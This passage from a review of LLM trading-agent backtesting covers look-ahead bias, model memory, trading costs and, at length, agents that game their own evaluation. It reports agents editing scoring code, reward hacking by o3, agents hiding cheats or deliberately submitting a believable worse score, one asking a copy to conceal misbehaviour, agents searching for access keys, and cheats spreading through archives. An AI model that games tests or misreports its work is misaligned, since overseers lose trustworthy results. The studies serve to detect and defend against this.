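Xu and colleagues found subtler versions of this problem in published systems. FinCon, a team of language-model agents, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. A company that failed early in the test would have had less time to reach 800. CryptoTrade, which trades cryptocurrencies, justified its choice of coins with market values from June 2024, although some of its tests covered 2023. Xu and colleagues do not estimate how much either choice raised returns. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the list of companies as it stood on each date. The newsletter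 nazymaltbridge describes FINSABER, a project that retested published trading agents this way and included companies that later disappeared.

### Purging and embargoes

A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as a stock's return over the next 20 days. The labels for Monday and Tuesday share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so their correlation is 0.95 even if daily returns are pure noise. If the test days are scattered among the training days, as happens when an agent picks its validation days at random, a model can score well by memorising the labels of neighbouring training days.

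Keeping the test days in one block reduces the problem but leaves an overlap at the edges. Suppose a researcher has 500 days of data, tests a model on days 201 to 300 and trains it on the rest. The label for day 190, a training day, depends on the price on day 210, which is inside the test block. The label for day 300, the last test day, depends on the price on day 320, which is in the training data.

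Purging removes every training day whose label period overlaps that of a test label. Here it removes days 181 to 200 before the test block and days 301 to 320 after it. An embargo removes a further stretch after the block, such as days 321 to 325, because market conditions carry over from one day to the next and a moving average on day 321 still contains prices from the test block. If the model uses long averages, the embargo has to be longer. Marcos López de Prado, who co-wrote *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, popularised both methods in a 2018 textbook.

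A loop that searches on earlier data and tests on later data needs only the gap before the test period. With 20-day labels, the design window has to end 20 days before the holdout begins. This discards little data, but one-year labels would mean discarding a whole year.

Purging does not fix problems with adjusted prices or missing companies. Xu and colleagues discuss two broader checks. The first alters future data to see whether any earlier decision changes, which it should not. The second runs the whole workflow on artificial data that contains no signal. A profit there suggests a flaw but does not show where it is, and it may be a false alarm. Some evaluators avoid part of the problem by accepting only rules written in a language that cannot refer to future data.

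### When the language model has read about the test period

None of these checks covers what a language model learned in training. A model trained on text up to 2025 may still use information about the winners and losers of 2020 when the simulated date is January 2020. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports a test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 with an error below 1% for dates within its training period, but did much worse on later dates.

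Researchers have tried to measure how much this memory matters by hiding names and dates. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) argues that tests with visible tickers cannot distinguish a model that has learned market patterns from one that has memorised history. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on 300 large Chinese stocks. The benchmark can replace each ticker with an alias and each date with a number. The agent receives only prices, trading volumes and measures derived from them.

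With real tickers, the agent gave reasons that the data did not contain. It described Kweichow Moutai, for example, as a "liquor leader". With aliases, it cited only momentum, volatility and similar measures. Zhu and colleagues tested one model, Step-3.5-Flash, in ten periods of about 43 trading days each and report these median returns:

| Information available to the agent | Names and dates visible | Names and dates hidden |
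|---|---|---|
| Stock identifiers only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A table of price measures | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Tools for looking up market data | −2.11% | −1.83% |

The first row shows that the model would trade on names alone, but it sensibly held cash when it saw only aliases. Zhu and colleagues write that the model declined to trade in all 25 cases with hidden tickers. This must refer to the identifiers-only setting, because the model did trade under aliases when it had price data.

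The other two rows show almost no difference in returns. Memory changed the model's reasons and some of its trades but did not raise its returns, even though nine of the ten periods were not strictly after its training cutoff. The evidence that memory inflates backtests is therefore weaker than the changed explanations suggest. However, this result comes from one model tested over short periods, and a model that remembers Chinese share prices poorly might still remember American ones well.

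Zhu and colleagues also tested ten leading models on the period from January 2024 to April 2026. They ran these tests only with names and dates hidden, so the comparison cannot show how much memory would have added to returns. Five of the ten models beat the index's 36.9% return. After returns from the market and from common styles such as momentum were subtracted, the contribution of stock selection ranged from +0.2% to −77.8% and was negative for nine models.

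The masking itself worked well. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the stock and date behind 200 masked samples. No model named the right stock on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time, and none identified both the stock (within five guesses) and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. Xu and colleagues caution that context can still identify an episode in other settings. For example, a masked news report about a bank collapse in March would still contain enough detail to identify the event.

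Hiding company names also removes knowledge that an investor could legitimately have used. Investors in 2024 knew that Kweichow Moutai sold liquor. A masked test is therefore harder than real investing, so a drop in performance under masking may not come from losing leaked future information.

The main alternative is to test a model only on dates after its training cutoff. *MemGuard-Alpha* cites a test in which a DeepSeek model's returns fell by about 22 percentage points after the cutoff. Xu and colleagues point out that the market also changes between the two periods, so a fall alone cannot prove that the earlier returns came from memory. A better comparison would include a "point-in-time" model, trained only on text from before both periods. If the market caused the decline, that model's returns should fall too. *MemGuard-Alpha* reports that ordinary models tended to do worse as they grew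 larger, while point-in-time models improved.

Cutoff dates are also unreliable. Kong and colleagues cite cases in which models knew about events after their stated cutoffs, and developers of closed models rarely disclose later updates. Even when the cutoff is reliable, the period left for testing is short. StockBench, a benchmark designed to avoid testing models on data they remember, ran its main test from March to June 2025. Over four months, a worthless strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.7. Part of the test period also becomes unusable for each new model with a later cutoff.

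Most of these studies examine agents that choose trades directly. Remembered prices are less useful to a research agent that writes a general trading rule, because the code cannot access the model's memory. The model could still write a remembered fact into the code, such as an instruction to hold Nvidia from 2023. It could also propose momentum rules because it has read that momentum worked in those years. Hiding names and dates would prevent the model from writing in facts about specific stocks, but not necessarily from favouring momentum rules.

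### Trades that nobody could have made

A backtest that uses only past information can still assume impossible trades. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that many studies fill every order completely at the observed closing price without discussing the choice. If a strategy needs that closing price to make its decision, the market has already closed by the time it can place the order. This simplification can distort comparisons between strategies, because a strategy that trades every day depends on its fill prices much more than one that trades once a year.

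Zhu and colleagues use stricter rules. Orders execute at the next day's opening price, and the agent cannot sell shares on the day it buys them. It also cannot buy a stock that has risen to its daily price limit, because there may be no sellers. Buying costs 0.05% and selling 0.15%, with a minimum charge per order.

Quantpedia's agent included an impossible trade in its backtest while replicating an anomaly that favours stocks with stable prices. Trading in one tiny company had stopped for weeks, so its unchanging price made it look like the most stable stock in the market. The strategy bought it, and a faulty price then gave the portfolio a gain of 76% in one month. Over 27 years, this inflated the portfolio's final value from about 16 to 38 times the starting capital. Screening out stocks with frozen prices or too little trading, and weighting the rest by company size, reduced that month's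 gain to 0.1%.

Trading costs can matter even when every trade is possible. One of Zhang's strategies sold a put option each morning on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and bought a cheaper one as protection. The options' strike prices were $5 apart and a standard contract covers 100 shares, so at most $500 was at stake. Zhang assumed a cost of 0.5% of that amount, or $2.50. After this cost, profit averaged $2.79 a day in the discovery period and $3.58 in validation.

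If the true cost were $5.00, the profit would fall to $0.29 and $1.08. At $5.29, the discovery profit would disappear. That break-even cost is less than 3 cents per share above the assumed cost, spread over two options. Zhang did not accept the strategy, because its profit after removing market drift was too uncertain, and concluded that researchers should measure trading costs before using up a holdout.

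A costless simulator gives a search no reason to avoid trading. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, illustrate the effect with a fixed formula that stands in for a language model's decisions. It combined recent price trends, large price jumps and market volatility to choose among ten large US stocks. Over the test period from January 2023 to June 2024, the results were:

| Cost per dollar traded | Formula's total return | Buying and holding all ten |
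|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147% | 120% |
| 0.10% | 131% | 120% |
| 0.25% | 108% | 120% |

These figures imply that the formula traded about 69 times its capital in 18 months. Its advantage over holding the stocks disappears at a trading cost of about 0.17%. At 0.10%, its Sharpe ratio was already lower, at 2.87 compared with 3.20. The ten stocks included Nvidia, Meta and Netflix, which helps explain why holding them more than doubled the money. Yao and Zheng present the example as an illustration and say it does not represent the wider market.

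Strategies that sell short must also pay to borrow the shares. Quantpedia gives the example of a portfolio that bets on short-term price reversals and has an annual turnover of around 2,200%. Every 0.1% in trading costs reduces its annual return by 2.2 percentage points, before any borrowing fees. Market impact is a further cost that grows with order size.

Kong and colleagues add the cost of running the language model. An agent that uses $20 of computing each trading day costs about $5,000 a year, which is half of a $10,000 account but only 0.05% of a $10 million one. The model's response time also delays its orders, so a realistic backtest should use the price when the answer arrives.

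Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a well-known system whose agents imitate the staff of a trading firm, on five stocks over one year. The Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The standard error for one year is about 1, so neither figure is good evidence of a profit. The published results also lack the detail needed to reconstruct all the costs.

### How rarely studies state their assumptions

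Two reviews from 2026 checked whether published trading studies describe their assumptions well enough for a reader to judge them. Yao and Zheng examined 30 studies and Xu and colleagues examined 18, with some overlap. The table shows how many studies described each assumption fully, partly or not at all, excluding studies to which the assumption did not apply.

| Assumption | Yao and Zheng: fully / partly / not at all | Xu and colleagues: fully / partly / not at all |
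|---|---|---|
| Timing | 7 / 19 / 4 | 0 / 14 / 0 |
| Trading costs | 0 / 14 / 16 | 0 / 7 / 7 |
| Choice of assets | not reported | 0 / 11 / 3 |
| What the model may remember | not examined | 0 / 5 / 11 |

The timing figures differ partly because Yao and Zheng looked at when orders execute, while Xu and colleagues also required authors to state when each kind of information became available. Neither review found a study with a complete account of its trading costs. Yao and Zheng conclude that authors usually describe how they designed their agents more clearly than how they tested them.

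Classifying papers' backtesting methods involves judgement. For CryptoTrade, Yao and Zheng found no treatment of costs, while Xu and colleagues found a proportional fee. Both reviews chose their samples by hand, so the proportions they report may not hold for the whole field. When a paper omits details of its backtest, readers can't tell whether the backtest was wrong.

Kong and colleagues reviewed a larger set of 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. Only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, and only two papers (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias. No single bias was discussed in more than 28% of the papers. These rates probably exaggerate the neglect in trading research, because the sample covers language models in finance generally, and a paper on summarising company reports has little reason to discuss trading costs. However, a paper that mentions a bias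 has not necessarily corrected it.

Kong and colleagues counted which biases the papers discussed but did not rerun the strategies. Their count therefore cannot support nazymaltbridge's claim that the review found most strategies with good results on training data failed to beat buying and holding once tested properly.

### Mistakes in backtests that agents write

Agents also introduce errors when they write the backtest. *BacktestBench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 language models written descriptions of strategies and asked them to retrieve the data, write the code and calculate the result. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 67% of the questions correctly, but only 52% of those about performance figures such as the Sharpe ratio. Some of the wrong answers were probably close, since an answer had to be within 0.001 of the correct value.

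Wang and colleagues examined cases in which Gemini 3 Pro had the right data but got the wrong answer. The code often left out the starting capital, so it lost the first day's return. This hardly matters over several years, but in the eight-day example it would turn a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 into −4.6. In one case, the model also misread the formula of a technical indicator, which changed the days on which the strategy bought. Another fault was opening a position on the last day and closing it the same day, which the rules prohibited. The benchmark sets trading costs to zero, so a model could get every answer right without accounting for them.

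These mistakes can raise or lower a backtest result. Those that raise it are more dangerous, because strategies that look poor get discarded or debugged, while those that look good move on to the next stage.

Quantpedia's nine replications produced both kinds of error. The agent built one strategy from a paper's abstract that bought recent winners, although the paper was about buying stocks that had fallen by at least half relative to the market. Another strategy used borrowed money to raise the market exposure of low-risk stocks to a standard level, so a stock with almost no market exposure required almost unlimited borrowing. Such stocks appeared in 153 of 276 months. A third backtest made no trades in its first year because its schedule skipped the starting date. The list of trades revealed this problem, which reading the code would not have done.

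One of the nine strategies seemed to survive on data from 2023 to 2025, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.95, but the agent's version differed from the one in the original paper. The paper's strategy used only stocks far below their highest price of the past year, buying the previous month's losers and shorting the winners. The agent instead bought stocks near their highs that had recently dipped, and shorted stocks far below their highs that had recently jumped. It also weighted all stocks equally, while the paper's strategy weighted them by company size.

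When rebuilt correctly, the strategy underperformed the market in those years, and none of the nine anomalies held up. Three years is too short a period to prove that the anomalies have disappeared. But the study's only positive finding had come from a coding mistake, which Quantpedia discovered by comparing the code with the paper.

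## Agents that choose, edit or misreport their own test

An agent that controls its own backtest can raise the result without improving the strategy. It can choose a validation method that overstates the model's performance, change the code that calculates the score, or run many valid tests and report only the best one. Choosing a poor validation method is often unintentional. Changing the scoring code is easier to detect, because the file no longer matches the original. With selective reporting, every reported number is correct, so only a complete record of the tests can reveal it.

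### Validation methods that flatter the model

Everesteer, a company that runs a prediction platform for AI agents, has tested how agents validate financial models. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave agents data on futures contracts with all names and dates hidden. Each row described one contract on one day using 178 features. The agents had to predict how the contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days. The researchers scored the predictions on four later periods of about a year each, using the information coefficient (IC).

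Ten prompts gave the agents increasing freedom. The strictest prescribed the model and left the agent only the choice of features, while the loosest asked only for a model "which scores high". Each of four Anthropic Claude models attempted every prompt five times, and 184 of the 200 runs produced valid predictions. In 162 of these, the agent also reported an IC from its own validation.

| Model | Runs that reported an IC | Overstated it by more than 0.2 | Median overstatement |
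|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 45 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Opus 5.5 | 45 | 5 | −0.004 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 42 | 18 | 0.014 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 16 | 0.243 |

In total, 39 runs overstated their IC by more than 0.2. For a typical run, which scored about 0.11 on the later periods, that would mean claiming nearly three times its actual IC or more.

Most of the large errors came from picking validation days at random, which allows the leak between neighbouring days that purging and embargoes remove. The agent did this in 28 runs, and 26 of them overstated the IC by more than 0.2. The 115 runs that validated on days in time order had a median error of −0.009, although in three of them Haiku made claims that its described methods could not explain.

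Of those 115 runs, 59 also used the validation days to tune the model, which should inflate the score through selection. Those 59 runs overstated the score by at most 0.037, so in this study a leaky split inflated scores far more than tuning on a split without leakage. This may not hold for a search for high Sharpe ratios, which are much noisier than an IC averaged over many contracts and days.

The training data included 14 targets besides the main one, and in one Haiku run the agent used them as features. Those targets were blank in the later periods, so the model lost its best inputs. The agent had claimed an IC of 0.87, but the model scored 0.017.

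Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the problem with random validation days and kept neighbouring days apart. On seven of the ten prompts, Sonnet used random validation days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. Another prompt prevented the error with a short instruction to leave a gap between training and validation days, and no claimed score there exceeded the later score by more than 0.049.

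A leaky validation may also lead an agent to choose a worse model. When the prompt asked for LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees, Sonnet's median overstatement was 0.40 and Haiku's was 0.45. The models they built scored 0.056 and 0.061, compared with 0.115 for Opus and 0.107 for Fable. One plausible reason is that random validation days favour settings that memorise neighbouring days. Bencsik and colleagues did not test this, and the difference between the four agents on that prompt was no longer significant after they corrected for their 27 statistical tests.

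Data leakage is more dangerous in a loop that stores programs by the score from their own validation. In this study, the median scores of the four models differed by less than 0.03 on the prompts that gave them the most freedom. A leak that raised a mediocre program's score by 0.2 would rank it above every program without a leak, and later rounds would build on it, including its way of splitting the data.

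### Choosing which test to believe

An agent with two honest tests can also choose the wrong one. In a second set of experiments, agents uploaded models to Everesteer's platform, could score them on a practice year, and then bet virtual money on them in four later rounds. The practice year's data happened to contradict the patterns in the training data. Across 361 models, practice scores and later scores had a correlation of −0.62.

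Eight agents reversed their predictions to fit the practice year, then bet on the reversed predictions. Five did so even though their own holdout had favoured the originals. Of the 25 bets on reversed predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other bets, though all the agents faced the same market history. One year was weak evidence against a training history of 25 years, although the reversal might have paid off if the market had continued to behave as it did in the practice year.

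No agent beat the platform's benchmark model, which returned 28.2% in virtual money. Opus 5.5 agents averaged 20.2% and Kimi K3 agents 11.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol agents averaged 2.2%, partly because half of them never placed a bet. These returns are payouts for accurate and original predictions, not trading profits.

Agreement between agents added little evidence, as in Gençay's repeated searches. When eight Opus agents had complete freedom over their models, their daily results were so similar that Bencsik and colleagues estimated the eight together provided about as much information as 1.2 independent agents.

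Bencsik and colleagues also tested for outright cheating in the 200 runs by leaving a decoy file of false answers where an agent searching the computer would find it. No run matched the false answers better than chance, which suggests that no agent copied the file. The test could not detect an agent that found the file and decided against using it. Behaviour was more mixed at hackathons where people ran their own agents on the platform. Some agents searched the computer for access keys, while others refused to copy other participants' models.

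### Changing the scoring code

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents interfere with an evaluator they can edit. The agents' three machine-learning tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each attempt took place in a fresh folder containing the training code, the scoring code and the data. The system logged every edit and every file that the training code opened, and compared the reported score with one from an untouched copy of the scoring code.

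Atinafu and Cohen used four settings that combined two protections. Locking the evaluator means an untouched copy determines the score, whatever the agent does to its own copy. Blocking the test data means the training code cannot open it. They first ran scripted attacks that tried to alter the scoring code and read the test data, then let ordinary agents try to improve the score.

| Setting | Scripted attacks that succeeded | Ordinary attempts with a compromised score |
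|---|---|---|
| No protection | Both | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | Reading the test data | 0% |
| Test data blocked | Altering the scoring code | 50% |
| Both protections | Neither | 0% |

Each protection stopped only the scripted attacks on its own weakness, and attacks that no protection stopped worked every time. The ordinary agents tried to change the scoring code in half of their attempts without being asked, but never tried to read the test data. Locking the evaluator kept their changes from affecting the score.

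The 50% figure is an average over equal numbers of ordinary attempts from two types of agent, so it would be the same if one type always edited the scoring code and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen do not give separate rates in their text. They also count any edit to the scoring script as an attempt to tamper, which would include a clumsy change by a confused model. However, reported scores did rise well above the true ones when the evaluator was open.

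The two language models tested, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, are also far weaker than those that run research loops today. A stronger model would find more ways to alter a score, but it might also follow the user's intentions better. The result about locking is more likely to hold for stronger models, because it depends on where the scoring code runs, though Atinafu and Cohen did not test attempts to break out of the working folder.

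Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25–31% for ordinary agents. A loop that normally completes 100 experiments a night would complete about 76 to 80. This slowdown is modest compared with the lasting damage one false score can do in a loop that keeps only improvements, since every later candidate must beat a score that may be impossible to reach without cheating.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of research-engineering tasks, such as making a program faster, it did so in at least 30% of runs, and on one of these tasks in every run. In some cases the model returned an answer the scorer had already calculated, and in others it replaced part of the scoring code.

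A likely reason for the gap is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on the research-engineering tasks. METR says the cause could also be greater difficulty or differences in the surrounding software. These tasks resemble a research loop, in which an agent works for a long time to raise a visible number. The people who attempted METR's tasks for comparison were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, these people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

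These rates may be too low. METR found some cases by inspecting unusually high scores and others by having a second model read the records. In a check on runs by an earlier Claude model, the two methods together found five cases, only two of which were found by both. Looking for implausible Sharpe ratios would likewise miss failed attempts and cheats that produce moderate scores.

### Reporting only the good results

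P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one that happens to be statistically significant. Suppose an agent tests a worthless strategy on every combination of four starting dates and five groups of stocks. If the 20 results were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlap between the samples lowers this figure, but it stays above the 5% that a reader of the final report would assume.

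A locked evaluator doesn't prevent p-hacking, because it calculates all 20 results correctly. A trial ledger reveals p-hacking, but only if someone compares the report with the ledger and the agent hasn't tested ideas in its own scripts.

The Everesteer results give a rough upper limit on the harm selective reporting did there. Except in the three Haiku runs, agents that validated in time order claimed scores close to those their models later got, so any unreported attempts cannot have inflated the claims much. But the comparison measures only the final error, not how many validation results an agent saw before choosing one to report. The same behaviour would have done more harm if the score had been noisier.

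How researchers treat cheating can also change a result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It published three estimates:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
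|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the suspect runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks and gave a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Anyone summarising a trading search faces a similar choice when some of its trials turn out to be faulty. Publishing the result under each treatment, as METR did, shows readers how much the result depends on that choice.

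### What would show that an agent knew

A false result alone doesn't show whether an agent cheated or made a mistake. The overstated ICs look mostly like mistakes. The Everesteer researchers scored each run on its predictions for the later periods, so an agent gained nothing by exaggerating its validation results. The weakest model made the largest errors, and telling agents how to split the data prevented them.

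Instructions did much less to stop o3. METR tried different instructions on one task, including requests not to cheat and to solve it in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. These requests made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to game the score. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of 20 runs included such a plan. Separately, after o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intentions. It answered no all ten times, although on some other tasks it consistently judged its reward hacking acceptable.

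An answer given afterwards can show that a model is able to recognise the problem, but not that this knowledge guided its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct test of reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking need not involve cheating, since the grader may reward good work, and a model may also cheat out of habit without thinking about a grader.

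Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish without it. If the model ignores the grader, both copies should behave the same way or side with the leadership.

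The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the experiments, describes the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

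The trend also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. As training continued, the models more often sided with the grader against users, the company's leadership or an invented law. Their choices between the other parties changed little, so it is unlikely that the models had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

The method has weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users, the test still found a slight preference for the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to incomplete training rather than to the test. The results for o3 come from versions that never had safety training, so they show what reward training can produce but not how a released model behaves.

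The results suggest that an instruction to look for real signals may influence an agent in a research loop less than the rule that decides what the loop keeps. An archive of past successes gives the agent more evidence about that rule. If several stored strategies ignore trading costs, a reward-seeking agent can infer that the evaluator doesn't check for them. This extrapolates from experiments on programming, but it follows directly from the definition of reward-seeking.

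An agent's written reasoning can confirm that it meant to cheat, but an agent may also cheat intentionally without saying so. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on programming tasks with tests that the models could bypass. Two of the models almost always omitted or disguised a confirmed cheat in the accompanying reasoning, and the other two did so about 30% of the time.

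Concealment is stronger evidence that an agent considers its behaviour improper, because it would otherwise have no reason to hide it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR mentions incidents reported by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Any check that flags only extreme results would miss an agent that aims for a believable score, such as a trading agent that stops at a Sharpe ratio of 1.5.

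### How stored successes spread a shortcut

When a research loop shows agents earlier successes, later agents may copy a shortcut from one of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this copying in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agent sessions. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions required agents to report faulty tests and prohibited code aimed at particular test cases.

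Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows below come from several of them, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record of earlier work | 6% |
| An empty record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
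| A cheat presented as the agent's own accepted attempt | 86% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read, nearly always marked as rejected | 34% |

One sentence about how acceptance works was enough to start the cheating. An agent in a research loop gets much the same information when it is told that any change that improves the score will be kept. The row about an agent's own earlier work also resembles a research loop, in which one model is often given programs it wrote in previous rounds.

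Vaid offers two explanations, and both could be true. The word "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why changing the label had such a large effect. The stored program also demonstrates a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected.

The tasks could not be solved honestly, which probably raised the rate of cheating. This limits how far the figures apply to ordinary programming, but the tasks resemble a common situation in finance, where the data contain no signal and only luck or a flaw in the test can raise the score.

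With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues showed 14 models programs written by agents that had learned to bypass tests. With ten such examples, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 produced a bypass in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 failed a task and could try again after reading the error messages, it produced a bypass in up to 29% of cases.

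Hu and colleagues also worked out when a shortcut spreads through successive generations of programs. Suppose that a small fraction *x* of the accepted programs contain the shortcut and that each agent sees *k* of them, drawn at random. The chance that one of the *k* contains it is about *kx*. Let *θ* be the probability that an agent who sees one such program submits a successful copy of the shortcut, and *u* the probability that an agent who sees none submits an honest program that passes. In the next generation, there are about *kxθ* accepted shortcuts for every *u* accepted honest programs, so the fraction becomes roughly

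*x* × *kθ*/*u*.

The shortcut spreads if *kθ*/*u* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. With five examples and a 60% success rate for honest programs, it spreads only if agents copy it more than 12% of the time. Honest improvements are much rarer in a research loop. Karpathy's agent found 20 in 700 experiments, or 2.9%. At that rate, if each agent were shown two earlier programs, as in FunSearch, the shortcut would spread if agents copied it more than 1.4% of the time.

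The formula is only approximate for a real loop. Archives slow the change by keeping old programs, but they also tend to show the highest scorers, which favours a shortcut that inflates the score. In the experiments, honest solutions generally displaced the shortcut across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, however, it persisted in several models after its original source had gone, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one shortcut became more common from one generation to the next. The reasons given for it in the code comments also became more persuasive.

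Warnings help most before a cheat is marked as accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, after an honest teammate warned them, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Starting with a fresh agent also helped. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

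A research loop should therefore keep its archive of examples separate from its trial ledger. The ledger must keep disqualified strategies, marked as such, so that the trial count stays correct. The agent does not need to see them, and many agents copied strategies despite a "rejected" label. Agents cannot copy code they never see, though Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread.

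A second model can review each program before it enters the archive. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the reviewers blocked most shortcuts, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most let more shortcuts through when they could see that the program had passed its tests, so a reviewer of trading strategies should probably judge the code without seeing the strategy's Sharpe ratio.

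## Writing the reward for a research agent

A locked evaluator ensures that a score follows its formula, but not that the formula rewards the right thing. The loop keeps whatever raises the reward, so the search can exploit any gap between the reward and future profit. Changing the formula to close one gap usually opens another.

| Reward | What it blocks | New target it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Sharpe ratio | Raising the score by borrowing more | Few trades, hidden crash risk, capped gains |
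| Profit after costs and market impact | Winning by hardly trading, or by trading as if it were free | Larger positions, errors in the cost model |
| Weighted composite | Winning on one measure alone | Whichever component is easiest to move |
| Composite with penalties | Behaviour beyond the penalty's limit | Staying just inside the limit |
| Set of gates | Offsetting a bad result with a good one | Barely passing every gate |

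### Raw scores, composites and gates

A raw Sharpe ratio can also reward a strategy for not finishing the test. In *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark in which language models manage portfolios for 26 fortnightly rounds, the highest Sharpe ratio was an artefact, apparently because the model that earned it had completed only five rounds. The benchmark therefore ranks models by their average percentile on five qualities, including reliability. In a research loop, however, an agent could raise a candidate's percentile by submitting worse candidates.

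The stated weights of a composite can be misleading. When MadEvolve searched for better Bitcoin forecasts, Kvasiuk and colleagues used the reward

score = 0.4 × R² + 0.3 × IC + 0.3 × ICIR/5,

where ICIR is the average daily information coefficient (IC) divided by its standard deviation. R² has the largest weight, but its values for minute-by-minute returns are tiny. The search raised the score from 0.085 to 0.128. About 73% of that gain came from the ICIR, 25% from the IC and only 2% from R², even though R² doubled. In practice, the loop was mostly optimising the steadiness of the forecast.

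A badly scaled penalty can dominate the reward. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) describes a trading agent whose reward combined daily return with a penalty for the average loss on the worst days. The penalty was about 33 times as large as the return, so the agent minimised risk and never moved between assets as market conditions changed. If a penalty applies only above a threshold, an agent can avoid it by staying below the threshold. The agent in Nunchi's experiments escaped a turnover penalty this way, by shrinking every position.

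*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) lists other ways to combine rewards when training language models, such as normalising each one before adding them or turning some into constraints. Normalising would have fixed both scaling problems. But if the evaluator divides each measure by its spread among recent candidates, the agent can make a measure count for more by submitting candidates that barely differ on it.

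Gates prevent trade-offs, since no amount of profit makes up for a failed condition. But a set of several gates is less strict than it looks. Suppose a worthless strategy has a 20% chance of passing each of five gates. If the gates were independent, one such candidate in 3,125 would pass them all, and a search of 1,000 would still have a 27% chance of finding one. Gates that all use the same returns are far from independent, so the real pass rate could be much closer to 20%. A gate also doesn't measure how far a candidate is above the limit, so the loop needs another score to choose among those that pass.

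### A measure that resists manipulation

Ingersoll and Welch, with Goetzmann and Spiegel, worked out what a performance measure must look like if an investor without information is to have no way of raising it. Their measure resembles an average of power utility, a standard way for economists to describe an investor who dislikes risk:

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δ*t*) × ln[(1/*T*) × Σ((1 + *r*ₜ)/(1 + *f*ₜ))^(1 − ρ)].

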